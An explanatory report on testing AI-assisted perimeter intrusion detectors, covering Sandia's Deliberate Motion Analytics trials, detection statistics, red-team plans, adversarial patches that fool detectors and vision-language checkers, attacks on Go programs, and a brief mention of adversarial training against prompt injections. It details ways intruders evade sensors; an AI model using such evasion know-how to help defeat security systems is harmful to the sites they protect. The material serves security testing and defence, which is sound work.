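For decades, nuclear regulators have asked for controlled trials of perimeter sensors. When testers follow a written list of crossings, the results are repeatable and a regulator can compare systems, but a real intruder may do something that isn't on the list. Sandia National Laboratories has used such lists to test a system called Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), and in 2025 it planned a trial in which teams would invent their own attacks.

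### Written lists of approaches

The main US document is Regulatory Guide 5.44, and the NRC issued its third revision in 1997. The NRC's 2023 draft guide is a proposed fourth revision, which *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) still described as forthcoming in April 2026. Under the 1997 guide, a system should detect a person weighing at least 35 kg who is running, walking, crawling, jumping or rolling through the perimeter. Both the 1997 guide and the draft limit nuisance alarms to one per zone per day.

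The guide defines running as crossing at about 5 metres a second, and crawling as lying flat and advancing at about 3 centimetres a second. It also assumes that intruders are determined and knowledgeable, so testers should find the weakest spot in each segment of the perimeter and the approach most likely to succeed there. Bad weather may be a good time to try it. Testers then make 30 attempts using all the applicable approaches, and the system should detect all 30.

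Thirty detections in 30 attempts support the 90% requirement only for that mixture of approaches. If testers tried each of the five approaches six times and the sensor detected all six crawls, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it detects crawlers at least about 61% of the time. Under the guide, testers who can't try every approach equally often should try the hardest one more often, which partly addresses this problem.

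It also lets testers make ten more attempts if the system misses one and nobody finds a fault. The segment then passes with 39 detections out of 40. For a segment with a true detection probability of exactly 90%, the extra attempts raise the chance of passing from about 4% to about 9%.

The guide dates from a time of microwave beams, taut wires and buried cables. A tester can look for a dip in the ground where somebody might crawl under a microwave beam. The approach a trained model is least likely to detect may depend on its training recordings, which a tester can't learn about by inspecting the perimeter.

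Britain's i-LIDS benchmark for video detectors had a more detailed list. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011) lists nine approaches for the "sterile zone", a strip between two security fences: body drag, crawl, creep walk, crouch run, crouch walk, log roll, run, walk and walk with a ladder. Jumping isn't among them. The distractions include squirrels, insects on the camera, shadows through the fence and the camera switching between colour and monochrome.

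The Home Office divided the footage into three equivalent sets. Manufacturers could obtain two to develop and check their systems, while government testers kept the third for evaluation and kept the pass mark secret. This made it hard to tune a detector to the test clips, but manufacturers still knew which nine approaches to expect.

The evaluation combined two measures in one score. Recall, r, is the share of intrusions that the system detected, and precision, p, is the share of its alarms that were genuine:

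F1 = (1 + α) × r × p / (r + α × p)

The weight α was 0.65 for systems that alert an operator in real time. If the nine approaches were equally common, a detector that made no false detections and missed only the intruders who dragged themselves along the ground would have a recall of 8/9 and a score of about 0.95. Manufacturers needed a score of only 0.7 on the public test footage to apply, but the secret pass mark was considerably higher.

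The Home Office stopped distributing the footage in November 2014, according to the web page for its *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) user guide*. The British testing organisation BRE continued to offer sterile-zone evaluations.

### How Deliberate Motion Analytics decides

Sandia developed Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) with a small company, Management Sciences, to combine commercial sensors and raise an alarm only when something moves purposefully towards a protected site. The sensors can then stay sensitive while software sorts the alarms, as at the ReKon barrier. A radar screenshot in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) shows about 100 nuisance alarms and one real alarm during a brief shower.

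Each sensor first reports the time and place of anything it detects. DMA then tries to link these points into tracks. If a person 10 metres from the fence is walking at 1 metre a second, a second later they should be about 9 or 11 metres from it, depending on their direction. A point 30 metres from the fence probably belongs to something else. A method called a Kalman filter makes these predictions and corrects them with each new measurement.

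Several explanations often fit the same points. Three points might come from one person, or from two gusts of wind and a bird. Multi-hypothesis tracking keeps the competing explanations open until later points favour one of them.

DMA next considers how the track behaves. In a patent on an earlier version, Russell, Small and colleagues (2018), in *VMD fused radar*, describe weighing features such as speed, direction, the number of points and which sensors reported them. A Bayesian network, which represents how different pieces of evidence bear on a conclusion, combines the features and updates the result as new points arrive. The basic rule is

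new odds of an intruder = old odds × (probability of the evidence if it is an intruder / probability if it is clutter)

Suppose the odds that a track is an intruder start at 1 to 10,000, and each new point is three times as likely to come from an intruder as from clutter. After five points the odds are about 1 to 41. After ten they are about 6 to 1 in favour of an intruder, and after 15 they are more than 1,400 to 1. The points in this example are independent, but a single gust can produce many related points, which a real system has to give less weight.

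If the track shows deliberate movement towards the site, DMA raises an alarm and a camera turns to the location so an operator can check. DMA can rely on one sensor alone, for example when a camera pointing into the sun misses someone whom a radar detects. At other times, it can require a second sensor to confirm the detection.

### How much of it is learned

Sandia calls DMA artificial intelligence, but its descriptions differ on whether the software learns from examples. The 2018 patent describes tracking and a Bayesian network but no training on recorded intrusions. *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (Russell, 2021) adds machine learning to the list of methods, as do *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) and slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023). *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs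 and Microreactors* (Russell, April 2026) lists Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking but does not mention machine learning.

The developers may have removed a trained component, or only changed their terminology. Clustering, which groups similar data points, often counts as machine learning even without labelled examples. The 2021 and 2022 slides include no explanation of what the machine learning does or what data it used. The commercial video software that supplies some of DMA's data may also contain trained models.

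On this evidence, DMA is at most partly a learned detector, and its designers supplied its central idea about purposeful movement. In a vulnerability test, an unusual crawl could expose a gap in the video software's training data, which more recordings might fix. A failure in the central algorithm could instead come from an assumption about how intruders move, and more recordings might not correct that.

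### What 35 detections out of 35 support

Sandia tested DMA with radar and video in 2021, on rough ground with weeds and rocks outside a perimeter fence. People crossed at points along a 100-metre line, 35 times in each of four ways: walking at 1 foot a second, running at 10 feet a second or more, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on their bellies. Russell reports that DMA detected all 140 crossings.

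Russell gives a lower bound of 92% for each type of intruder. The reasoning is the same as for 30 detections out of 30. If p is the true probability of detection, the 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect run of independent attempts would happen only 5% of the time:

p^35 = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/35) = 0.918, or about 92%

This is a strong result for crawlers because Sandia tested them separately instead of including a few in a larger total. But each bound has its own 5% risk of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all four are right, we have to lower each to about 88%. Pooling the 140 crossings would give a bound of nearly 98%, but only for an intruder who chose among the four approaches at random.

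The bound also applies only to crossings like those in the test. Russell gives speeds for the walkers and runners but not for the crawlers, so it isn't clear whether the crawlers moved as slowly as the NRC's definition requires. At 3 centimetres a second, a person would take about 22 minutes to cross a zone 40 metres wide.

There was much less evidence on nuisance alarms. In 28 hours, the radar produced 15,388 of them and the video software 143,211, while DMA produced none. Russell still called it "premature" to give a nuisance alarm rate. A faulty camera or an unstable tower had probably inflated the video figure, and the data were too large for the team's analysis software.

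A rough calculation supports this caution. If nuisance alarms occur independently at an average rate of R a day, the chance of none in T days is e^(−RT), which equals 5% when R = 3.0/T. The test lasted 1.17 days, so a system averaging about 2.6 nuisance alarms a day would still have had a 5% chance of producing none. Under the same assumptions, showing a rate below one a day would take three days without an alarm.

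Three days would still be too short in practice, because nuisance alarms tend to cluster in bad weather. The NRC recommends collecting data for the first year after installation. In an encouraging example from Sandia National Laboratories, radar and video at a two-fence perimeter raised about 5,000 alarms on a rainy day, while the fused system had no nuisance alarms. This demonstrates the method, but one chosen day is too little data to estimate an annual rate.

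### What eight misses out of eight support

The same arithmetic gives an upper bound when a detector misses every attempt. With a probability of detection p, the chance of eight independent misses is (1 − p)^8. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.312, or about 31%

The eight Marines who approached DARPA's robot made at most six independent attempts. Their success is therefore consistent with a detector that catches up to 39% of such attempts. Even if all eight had made independent attempts, the limit would be 31%. The Marine disguised as a fir tree made only one attempt, so his success alone is consistent with a robot that detects that disguise up to 95% of the time.

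If a sensor misses an intruder once, testers know the evasion method can work, but they need many trials to learn how often it does. They may also wrongly abandon a method after trying it only once. A method that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing that single trial.

### Teams that invent their own attacks

Sandia discussed DMA's results with the NRC in July 2024. The NRC asked for a vulnerability assessment to find out whether the earlier tests had missed any unacceptable weaknesses. Russell's plan, dated September 2025, describes how Sandia intended to carry out the assessment with a radar, a lidar and a thermal camera with video software. The ground would be uneven, with plants mown to 3–6 inches.

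After baseline tests to confirm that the equipment worked, Sandia's security specialists and the algorithm's developers would make the first attempts to beat the system. Organisers would explain the sensors and the algorithm to them, and the team would then think of ways to get past or deceive the system and try them in the field. They would record the results and repeat the process several times.

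A second round would bring in outsiders. The plan lists NRC security specialists as a "must have", since the NRC had requested the study. It lists people from other national laboratories, the Energy Department's Composite Adversary Team and the Defense Department's Joint Ember Immune Team as "nice to have". Sandia hoped to hold these tests in March or April 2026, but travel budgets were uncertain. Specialists who couldn't come could suggest attacks by video for the DMA team to carry out.

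That substitute would make the method less useful, because people who try out their own ideas can notice why an attempt failed and change the next one. The DMA team might also carry out a suggestion less skilfully, or interpret it based on what they know about their own system.

For each successful attack, Sandia planned to determine whether the sensors had failed to detect the person or the algorithm had incorrectly linked or interpreted the sensors' reports. The plan excluded attacks on the computer system because the software was still in development.

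The results would also need an independent check before a nuclear plant relied on DMA. Horowitz quotes the NRC's draft guidance that new kinds of system need performance testing by both the plant's operator and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it helped to invent DMA, so a test by another body would be more convincing.

### A metal ball in place of a crawler

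The baseline tests in the 2025 plan use real walkers and runners, but replace crawlers, jumpers and rollers with a 12-inch aluminium sphere that testers drag across the ground. Each of the three tests takes place at 11 positions. Even detecting all 11 attempts would support a probability of detection of only about 76%, but Russell says these tests are meant only to show that the system works.

The choice of a sphere rests on radar cross section, which expresses the strength of an object's echo as an area. For a metal sphere much larger than the wavelength, this is the area of its outline:

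π × (0.152 m)² = 0.07 m²

Russell estimates a radar cross section of 0.1 square metres for a belly crawler and 0.3 for a person on hands and knees. The sphere returns a weaker echo than either, so it is harder to detect. Because an echo fades with the fourth power of distance, a radar that could just detect a belly crawler at 100 metres would detect the sphere only out to about 91 metres, other things being equal. The sphere also has the same cross section from every direction, which makes the test easy to repeat.

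The argument applies only to the radar. A crawling person gives off heat, has moving arms and legs, and covers a longer patch of ground in a camera image. The sphere has none of these features, so the camera software might ignore it but recognise a crawler. The software might also be poor at recognising crawlers, and the test wouldn't reveal this. A smooth metal ball may also return few laser pulses to a lidar. If only the radar detects the sphere, the test provides little evidence about the other two sensors.

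The sphere can travel straight along its line at a steady speed, while a real crawler may also pause, turn or speed up. This difference matters because DMA's decisions depend on how a track develops. Tests with the sphere can show that DMA follows a small radar target, but tests with real crawlers are needed to show whether it follows their movements.

Russell argues that jumpers and rollers would have larger radar cross sections than the sphere, and that nobody could jump over a detection zone 40 metres wide. Both points are reasonable, but a rolling person also changes shape in the camera image, and we can't judge the effect of that from a larger radar echo.

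The walkers and runners differ from the guide in the other direction, because they are probably easier to detect. Russell says it is hard to find 77-pound people to play intruders, so the testers would be larger than the smallest person the system has to detect.

These shortcuts matter less if the invited teams also crawl and roll. But the plan calls for repeating the baseline tests whenever the developers change the algorithm, and those tests alone might not reveal that a change had made DMA worse at detecting crawling people.

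### Newer results and classified weaknesses

In slides from April 2026, Russell reported more than 576 tests at a simulated small nuclear reactor, including 408 perpendicular crossings, 120 at corners and 48 diagonal ones. According to the slides, the results exceed the Energy Department's requirements for perimeters. Testing several directions is better than testing only straight crossings of one line, because the same sensors may record a different track when an intruder crosses at a corner or diagonally.

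A real site would add more variation. Horowitz notes that sunlight, wind and ground conditions differ along a perimeter, and thinks the NRC would probably want individual segments tested. He concludes in his slides that nuclear plants could use DMA, but would need performance tests and, in some designs, exemptions from existing rules.

Russell's April slides give June 2026 as the completion date for the vulnerability assessment. In the 2025 plan, any weaknesses were expected to be classified as secret. Most of the report would be "controlled unclassified information", a category with restricted distribution, and a separate appendix would hold the classified details.

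Even in their field notes, testers would record that DMA had detected Test 1 or missed Test 2 without describing the attack on the same sheet. The results alone would be unclassified, but the results combined with the attack descriptions might be classified.

Keeping a weakness secret protects sites that use the same equipment while engineers look for a fix. But nobody at the company that wrote DMA's code has a security clearance, so its programmers aren't allowed to know about such a weakness. As of September 2025, Sandia had not settled how the company could fix one under that restriction.

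The public evidence will tend to look better than the full evidence, because Sandia can publish 35 detections out of 35 but probably can't publish an attack that worked. The absence of known failures is therefore weak evidence that DMA has none. The secrecy isn't evidence of failures either, since the plan set out the classification rules before the tests began. Regulators with clearances can see more, so outsiders may eventually learn more from their decisions than from the published test scores.

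### Fixed lists and free invention

The written lists overlap a good deal, but each leaves something out:

| Behaviour | NRC guide, 1997 | i-LIDS sterile zone | DMA test, 2021 | DMA baseline plan, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking | Yes | Upright, creeping, crouching or with a ladder | Yes | Yes |
| Running | Yes | Upright or crouching | Yes | Yes |
| Crawling | Yes | Crawl and body drag | Hands and knees, and belly | Metal sphere |
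| Rolling | Yes | Yes | No | Metal sphere |
| Jumping | Yes | No | No | Metal sphere |
| Hiding under a box or imitating a tree | No | No | No | No |

Testers could easily add the trick in the last row to every list now that the Marines have tried it. They can add any known trick and then run repeated tests to measure how well a detector handles it. But the confidence bound for walkers or crawlers does not apply to a behaviour that the testers never tried.

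Teams that are looking for new weaknesses, rather than measuring known ones, should try many ideas before repeating any. Suppose a team can make 60 attempts, and one idea in 20 works half the time while the rest never work. Trying 60 ideas once each gives the team about a 78% chance of getting through at least once. Trying 12 ideas five times each lowers that chance to about 45%. The team can then repeat any attacks that succeed, or nearly do, to find out how reliable they are.

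If all 60 ideas failed, the same formula would put the average probability of detection for ideas like these at about 95% or higher. But a high average doesn't rule out a very effective attack that the team didn't think of. The bound also assumes that the ideas are independent, but people who attended the same briefing may think alike. Inviting several agencies reduces that risk.

Sandia's invited teams would have advantages over most intruders. They would know how DMA works, could practise on the real equipment, and would learn after each attempt whether the system had detected them. If a skilled team still failed, that would be much better evidence of security than detecting another 35 walkers. A team's success wouldn't necessarily mean that a stranger could do the same on a first attempt at a guarded plant.

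The outside tests were to last about a month, but a determined intruder might prepare for longer. The search also covers only one version of the software at one site. After the developers repair a weakness, they can add the attack that exposed it to the fixed list and use it to check whether a later change brings the weakness back. To find out whether the repair has opened a different gap, they need another team that is allowed to try new attacks.

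## Which defences hold when the intruder adapts?

Many defences stop the attack that prompted them, but an intruder who learns about a defence can change methods. A good test measures the defence against both the old attack and an attacker who has had time to adapt. Tests of physical sensors rarely include the second measurement, so some of the evidence comes from research on other systems, such as programs that play the board game Go.

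### Broader training

If engineers know which behaviour a detector misses, they can add recordings of it to the training data. Models trained on very large collections of images and text might cover behaviours that nobody thought to list. For example, an open-vocabulary detector searches an image for whatever a user describes in words, and a vision-language model gives text answers to questions about an image.

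There is good evidence that newer models have overcome some old attacks. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested eleven models on photographs of people wearing shirts patterned to fool older detectors. Every model found at least 95% of the people. Three of the eleven were ordinary detectors that recognise a fixed list of objects, and these found everyone, so the improvement doesn't depend on language or on an enormous model.

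Partly hidden people are probably also less of a problem for detectors trained on large collections, which contain many partly hidden objects. *SeamCam* (2026) reports that partial hiding alone doesn't systematically defeat such a detector, but its examples are animals, and camouflage still weakened detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), detectors trained on street scenes missed more pedestrians when part of the body was hidden. The miss rate rose by an average of about 21 percentage points for the lower body, 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head.

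A current general model would probably recognise a somersaulting Marine, because large image collections include gymnasts. Someone hidden under a cardboard box is harder to recognise, because the model would have to infer a person from the way the box moved.

Unusual poses remain difficult for at least some broadly trained models. In the rendered construction scenes that Agarwal and colleagues used, OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, found a share of workers 14.7 percentage points lower when standing workers were changed to other poses. The share fell by about 17 points for a small detector retrained on 200 construction images, so OWLv2's much broader training removed little of the gap. OWLv2 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

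Large image collections can also be unbalanced. Ono (2025), in *HitoMi-Cam*, cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in COCO, a widely used collection, are upright.

Camouflage is a further weakness. *SDDF* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) retrained eleven open-vocabulary detectors on camouflaged objects and tested them on familiar and new categories. The detectors' average precision ranged from 22.6 to 53.4 out of 100, and the team's own method reached 56.4. Naming an object wrongly also lowers these scores, so they don't measure how often a detector would miss a camouflaged soldier.

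Training only on images with hidden objects causes the opposite problem, false detections. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, found that two specialised models reported a camouflaged object in about 95% of scenes that contained none, because every image in their training data had contained one. Retraining with empty scenes and ordinary objects cut the rate to about 8%, and a new design reached 5%. At one image a second, a 5% rate would still produce 4,320 false detections a day.

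An attacker can also compute new patterns against the new models. Liang, Luo and Yuan did this for each of their eleven models, using full knowledge of its weights. They pasted a square patch onto the middle of each person and counted only images in which the model still found the person when a plain grey square of the same size was used instead. The new patches defeated ordinary and open-vocabulary detectors in 18% to 78% of these images, and small vision-language models in 9% to 58%.

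So breadth gave no general protection, although some models resisted the patches well. The most resistant, MiniCPM-V 4.6, found only 51% of pedestrians in a set of street images without patches, which makes it a poor choice for detecting intruders. LFM2.5-VL-3B found 88% of those pedestrians and failed on only 14% of the patched images in the main test. The patches were digital, so printed ones might work less well.

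Many of the vision-language models' failures would matter less to an alarm system. Three of the five models nearly always drew a box, and even a box in the wrong place might have led a guard to look at the screen. However, every test image contained one person, and the prompt asked for one box per image. A model that draws a box whenever asked would also raise an alarm over an empty field.

Broad training is harder for sensors other than cameras, because the internet has billions of photographs but very few recordings of people climbing fences fitted with optical fibre. *DUPLE* shows that the same kind of climb produces signals of different strength, frequency and rhythm at different installations, so a developer who pools recordings from many sites can't assume that a new fence will produce similar signals.

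### Using a second model to check alarms

A site can keep its detector sensitive and have a second model examine each alarm before an operator receives it. The second model can be large and slow because it examines only the alarms. This arrangement can reduce nuisance alarms without losing detections, but an intruder can escape notice by evading either model.

The earlier bell curves show both effects. Suppose the site lowers its threshold to about 1.3, so that 100 of its 1,000 daily harmless events raise an alarm, and adds a model that dismisses 99 of them. The checker accepts 95% of ordinary intruders who reach it. Its effect on a mimic, who scores around 2 on the first detector, depends on how often it recognises one:

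| Arrangement | Nuisance alarms a day | Ordinary intruders reported | Mimics reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone, threshold 3.1 | 1 | 82% | 14% |
| With a checker that recognises 95% of mimics | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| With a checker that recognises 10% of mimics | 1 | 95% | 8% |

A test that used only ordinary intruders would rate the two checkers equally.

*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on surveillance video, most of it showing crimes. The software checked one image per second against yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image showed fighting. The most reliable of four models flagged something in more than 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%.

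Up to a third of the videos therefore had no flag. Some of these may be reasonable misses, since the event can happen out of view. The models were also small, and stronger ones are now available. But the system raised no alert when a model gave an unclear answer, which would be risky at a guarded site. Sending unclear cases to an operator would be safer.

Developers don't always check the detections that a second model rejects. In *INSIGHT* (2026), a system for finding safety-related objects inside buildings, a question-answering model rejected 15,422 of 156,556 initial detections. Nobody reviewed the rejected images, so we don't know how many real objects the system wrongly discarded.

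A checker may also remove fewer false detections than its designers hoped. Venkat and Anjali used a model on the ground to check a drone's detections. With a standard detector on the drone, the change in false detections was indistinguishable from zero. The combined system still produced about 77 false detections a minute at two images a second, counting each image separately.

Some checkers use movement instead of language. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes one for drones that tests whether a tracked object moves like a person. On video without people, it reduced false detections from 0.012 to 0.004 per image at a moderate threshold. Such a filter would have difficulty with an intruder who rolls or hides under a box, because it relies on the kind of movement that those tricks remove.

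A disguise that fools the first detector can also fool a vision-language model used to check it. In an example from *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a model labelled a thermal image as a person with 96.3% confidence, but with an adversarial patch it labelled the image as a zebra with 91.8% confidence. The check would be more useful if the model also received an image from a different kind of camera.

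### Training against known attacks

When a red team finds a way past a detector, developers can add the attack to the training data. Experiments with Go-playing programs show how much this helps when the attacker keeps learning too.

KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beat KataGo despite being an otherwise weak player. The attacker led KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then captured the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this by hand and beat several top programs.

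*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was one KataGo's developers had already adopted, which was to add positions from the ring attack to its training games. For the second, the researchers trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds, in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender then learned to resist it. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, to see whether the network design caused the problem.

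| Defence | Games won by earlier attackers | Games won after retraining the attacker | Positions the defender examined per move in the retrained test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

The first two defences worked against attacks the program had trained on, but retrained attackers still often beat all three. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the same ring, similar enough that a human could defend against all of them about equally easily. The programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

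Retrained versions of KataGo were also vulnerable to unrelated attacks. One new attacker got the December 2023 version to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training this attacker took about 6% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. After the nine rounds, another new attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. A defender who can use more computation for each decision may therefore hold out longer. But after the developers updated KataGo again, a further attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move.

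A similar pattern appeared in a different task. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker then succeeded mostly by exploiting a different weak point.

Results with language models are more hopeful. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attackers and defenders against each other on a large scale, using prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The defenders became steadily better at resisting attacks kept out of training, and training against these attackers produced stronger defenders than the alternatives did. Some attackers settled on a narrow set of tricks, which limits what a defender can learn from them. Resisting held-out attacks is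 also easier than resisting a new attacker trained against the finished defender.

Physical intruders have less opportunity to practise than the Go attackers, because a person can't approach a guarded fence as often as a program can play Go. One of those attackers needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor before it won most games at a modest search level. But an intruder with a copy of the detector could rehearse elsewhere, and someone designing a printed pattern could do most of the work on a computer.

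Go should also have been easy to defend, because the rules allow only certain moves and the programs already played better than people. By contrast, a person approaching a sensor can continuously vary their posture, clothing, speed and route. Retraining on known attacks is still worthwhile, because Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that doesn't change takes few resources, and an intruder copying a trick from the news may not know how to change it.

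### Flagging the unfamiliar

Instead of trying to train on every behaviour, a site can add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. One common method stores the average μ and the standard deviation σ of each feature for each class of object. It then measures how far a new input x is from a class:

D² = sum over all features of ((x − μ) / σ)²

The software calculates D for every class and keeps the smallest value. If the nearest class is further away than a chosen limit, the input counts as unfamiliar. More elaborate versions account for features that vary together.

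The earlier example of an object's height divided by its width shows the effect. Suppose walking people average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, foxes average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the limit is 3:

| Object | Ratio | Distance from walkers | Distance from foxes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person under a box | 1.5 | 3.75 | 4.0 | Flagged |
| Tarpaulin blowing past | 1.5 | 3.75 | 4.0 | Flagged |
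| Person crawling flat | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.5 | Treated as a fox |

The method catches the person under the box, whom an ordinary classifier might have dismissed. But it also flags the tarpaulin, and it accepts the crawling person because the closest known class is foxes. An intruder can respond by looking more like a known class, as mimics already try to do. Adding features such as heat or gait might expose the crawler, but each one also adds a way for harmless objects to look unusual.

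Unusual but harmless events are much more common than intruders. If 3% of a site's 1,000 daily harmless events are unfamiliar, the new detector adds 30 nuisance alarms a day. The first snow of the year could make nearly everything unfamiliar. Raising the limit removes some of these alarms, but it also lets through intruders who look more unusual.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) measured false alarms from software that looks for abnormal events in surveillance video. With the threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal images, the median was 31,931 false alarms an hour. The cameras recorded ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the software flagged almost every image.

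The software raised 26,406 false alarms an hour when tested on the same collection of video used to train it, and 32,456, or about 90% of all images, when tested on a different collection. A program that flagged nine images in ten at random would also catch 90% of the abnormal ones, so the software had no useful ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones in a new place. These figures count individual images. Grouping consecutive ones would give an operator fewer alarms, but it wouldn't help the software tell abnormal events from normal ones.

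The audit used general-purpose image features, and a detector designed for one fence could do better. A site can also use the flags without sounding an alarm each time, by saving unfamiliar events for later review or turning a second camera towards them. Developers would then learn which examples the training data lacks, but the site would respond more slowly to a real intruder.

### When two sensors share a weakness

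Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of intruders. If an alarm from either is enough, an intruder escapes only when both miss:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two sensors each miss 10% of intruders and their misses are independent, 1% of intruders evade both (10% × 10%). But if everyone the first sensor misses also evades the second, 10% evade both, and the second sensor adds no detections.

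A single behaviour can push the result towards the worse figure. Suppose 90% of the people in a test walk and 10% crawl. Each sensor misses 2% of walkers and 82% of crawlers, or 10% of people overall. Even if the two sensors' misses are independent within each group, both sensors miss 6.8% of people overall. An intruder who knows about the weakness will crawl, and both sensors will miss him 67% of the time.

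The rule for combining the sensors matters too. In this example, each sensor also raises an alarm for 1% of the site's 1,000 harmless events a day, independently of the other:

| Rule | Nuisance alarms a day | Detection if all misses were independent | Actual average detection | Detection of crawlers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either sensor can raise the alarm | 20 | 99% | 93% | 33% |
| Both sensors must agree | 0.1 | 81% | 87% | 3% |

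Requiring both sensors to trigger nearly eliminates nuisance alarms, but it also lets almost every crawler through. Average detection still looks better than the independent calculation predicts, because the sensors share this weakness and agree more often about walkers. In practice, a deer can trigger a radar and a thermal camera together, so requiring agreement would remove fewer nuisance alarms than the table suggests.

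Detectors with different sensors can still share a weakness if their training data has the same gap. Three of the detectors that Kramer and colleagues tested combined lidar with colour and thermal cameras, but their scores on people lying down also fell almost to zero when the training data left out that pose.

Combining sensors still helped in that study. PaintFusion had the best overall score and beat the average lidar-only detector at every distance. However, a lidar-only detector scored best on people lying down.

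A second sensor helps more against an adaptive intruder if it relies on a different cue from the first. Ono argues that systems combining visible and thermal images often still recognise people by shape. His camera measures how clothing reflects three visible bands of light and one at the edge of the infrared, and does not use shape. In a simulated search and rescue scene, it reached an average precision of 93.5%, compared with 53.8% for the best image-based model tested.

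The clothing camera also has weaknesses. In a basic outdoor test, it detected 71 of 84 types of clothing, so an intruder could look for one of the 13 it missed. It needs daylight and a calibration for each scene, and it can't measure clothing hidden under a box or branches. Ono presents it as a complement to ordinary detectors, which seems right, because a crawler in ordinary clothes would have trouble evading the clothing camera, and the image-based model would more easily detect someone walking upright in unusual fabric.

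Deliberate Motion Analytics can avoid the worst result in the table because it doesn't always need a second sensor to agree, but both sensors then share its tracking software.

### People and simple sensors as a backstop

People can recognise an intruder from clues that models use poorly. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested 22 models that accept images and text on questions about partly hidden objects, and the best model scored 27.4 points below people. In *ChromouVQA* (2025), people also did much better than models at finding shapes hidden among coloured dots, though special training raised one model's accuracy to 60.6%. Models have improved quickly since these tests, so the gaps may now be smaller.

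A person who sees a box crossing a traffic circle can also ask why it is moving. But operators usually see only what the detector reports, and they stop trusting alarms if too many are nuisances. At ten seconds per clip, checking all 1,000 daily events at the example site would take nearly three hours. Checking ten alarms would take less than two minutes, but the operator would miss anyone the detector had dismissed.

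A site could also have operators review a small random sample of dismissed events. This is a weak defence against a first attempt but a better one against an intruder who practises at the fence. With a 5% sample, a single dismissed attempt has a 5% chance of being reviewed. If someone rehearses 14 times and every attempt is dismissed, the chance that at least one is reviewed rises to 51% (1 − 0.95^14). If the operator recognises it, the site learns about the method.

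Simple sensors without a trained model can catch intruders that a learned sensor misses. A beam across a doorway reacts when anything blocks it, and a contact switch reacts when the door opens. Neither relies on learned examples of what an intruder looks like, so a disguise such as a fir tree costume makes no difference. An intruder can still climb over a beam or enter through a wall, and someone with technical knowledge may disable the switch.

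These sensors work best where harmless events are rare. A beam across open grass will detect foxes, but one in a locked corridor at night should seldom detect anything. But an alarm from the corridor comes late, perhaps when the intruder is only a few metres from the target. A strong door or a second locked room can give the guards more time.

It also matters whether the trained model can overrule the simple sensor. At the ReKon barrier, the model at first dismissed some belly crawls that the beams had registered. Sending alarms from some simple sensors directly to a guard would prevent such misses. Sending them from every beam on the perimeter would bring back the nuisance alarms, so a site would have to reserve the direct connection for places such as doors and inner corridors.

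### What GARD and SABER have delivered

DARPA has funded two programmes on attacks against trained models. It created the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), to produce defences against a broader range of attacks, because existing defences protected only against specific attacks that researchers had defined in advance (DARPA, 2019).

The clearest public products of DARPA's GARD programme are tools for researchers. One is Armory, a testbed for running a defence against known attacks under different conditions, according to DARPA (2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that GARD helped to develop but did not start. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the agency passed GARD's technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

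These tools make it easier to compare defences and repeat tests, but they don't show whether a defence will resist an attack that isn't in the testbed, which was the problem GARD set out to solve.

The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on testing complete military systems. DARPA says in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and conditions. SABER is meant to assemble a red team to attack AI-enabled vehicles in field exercises.

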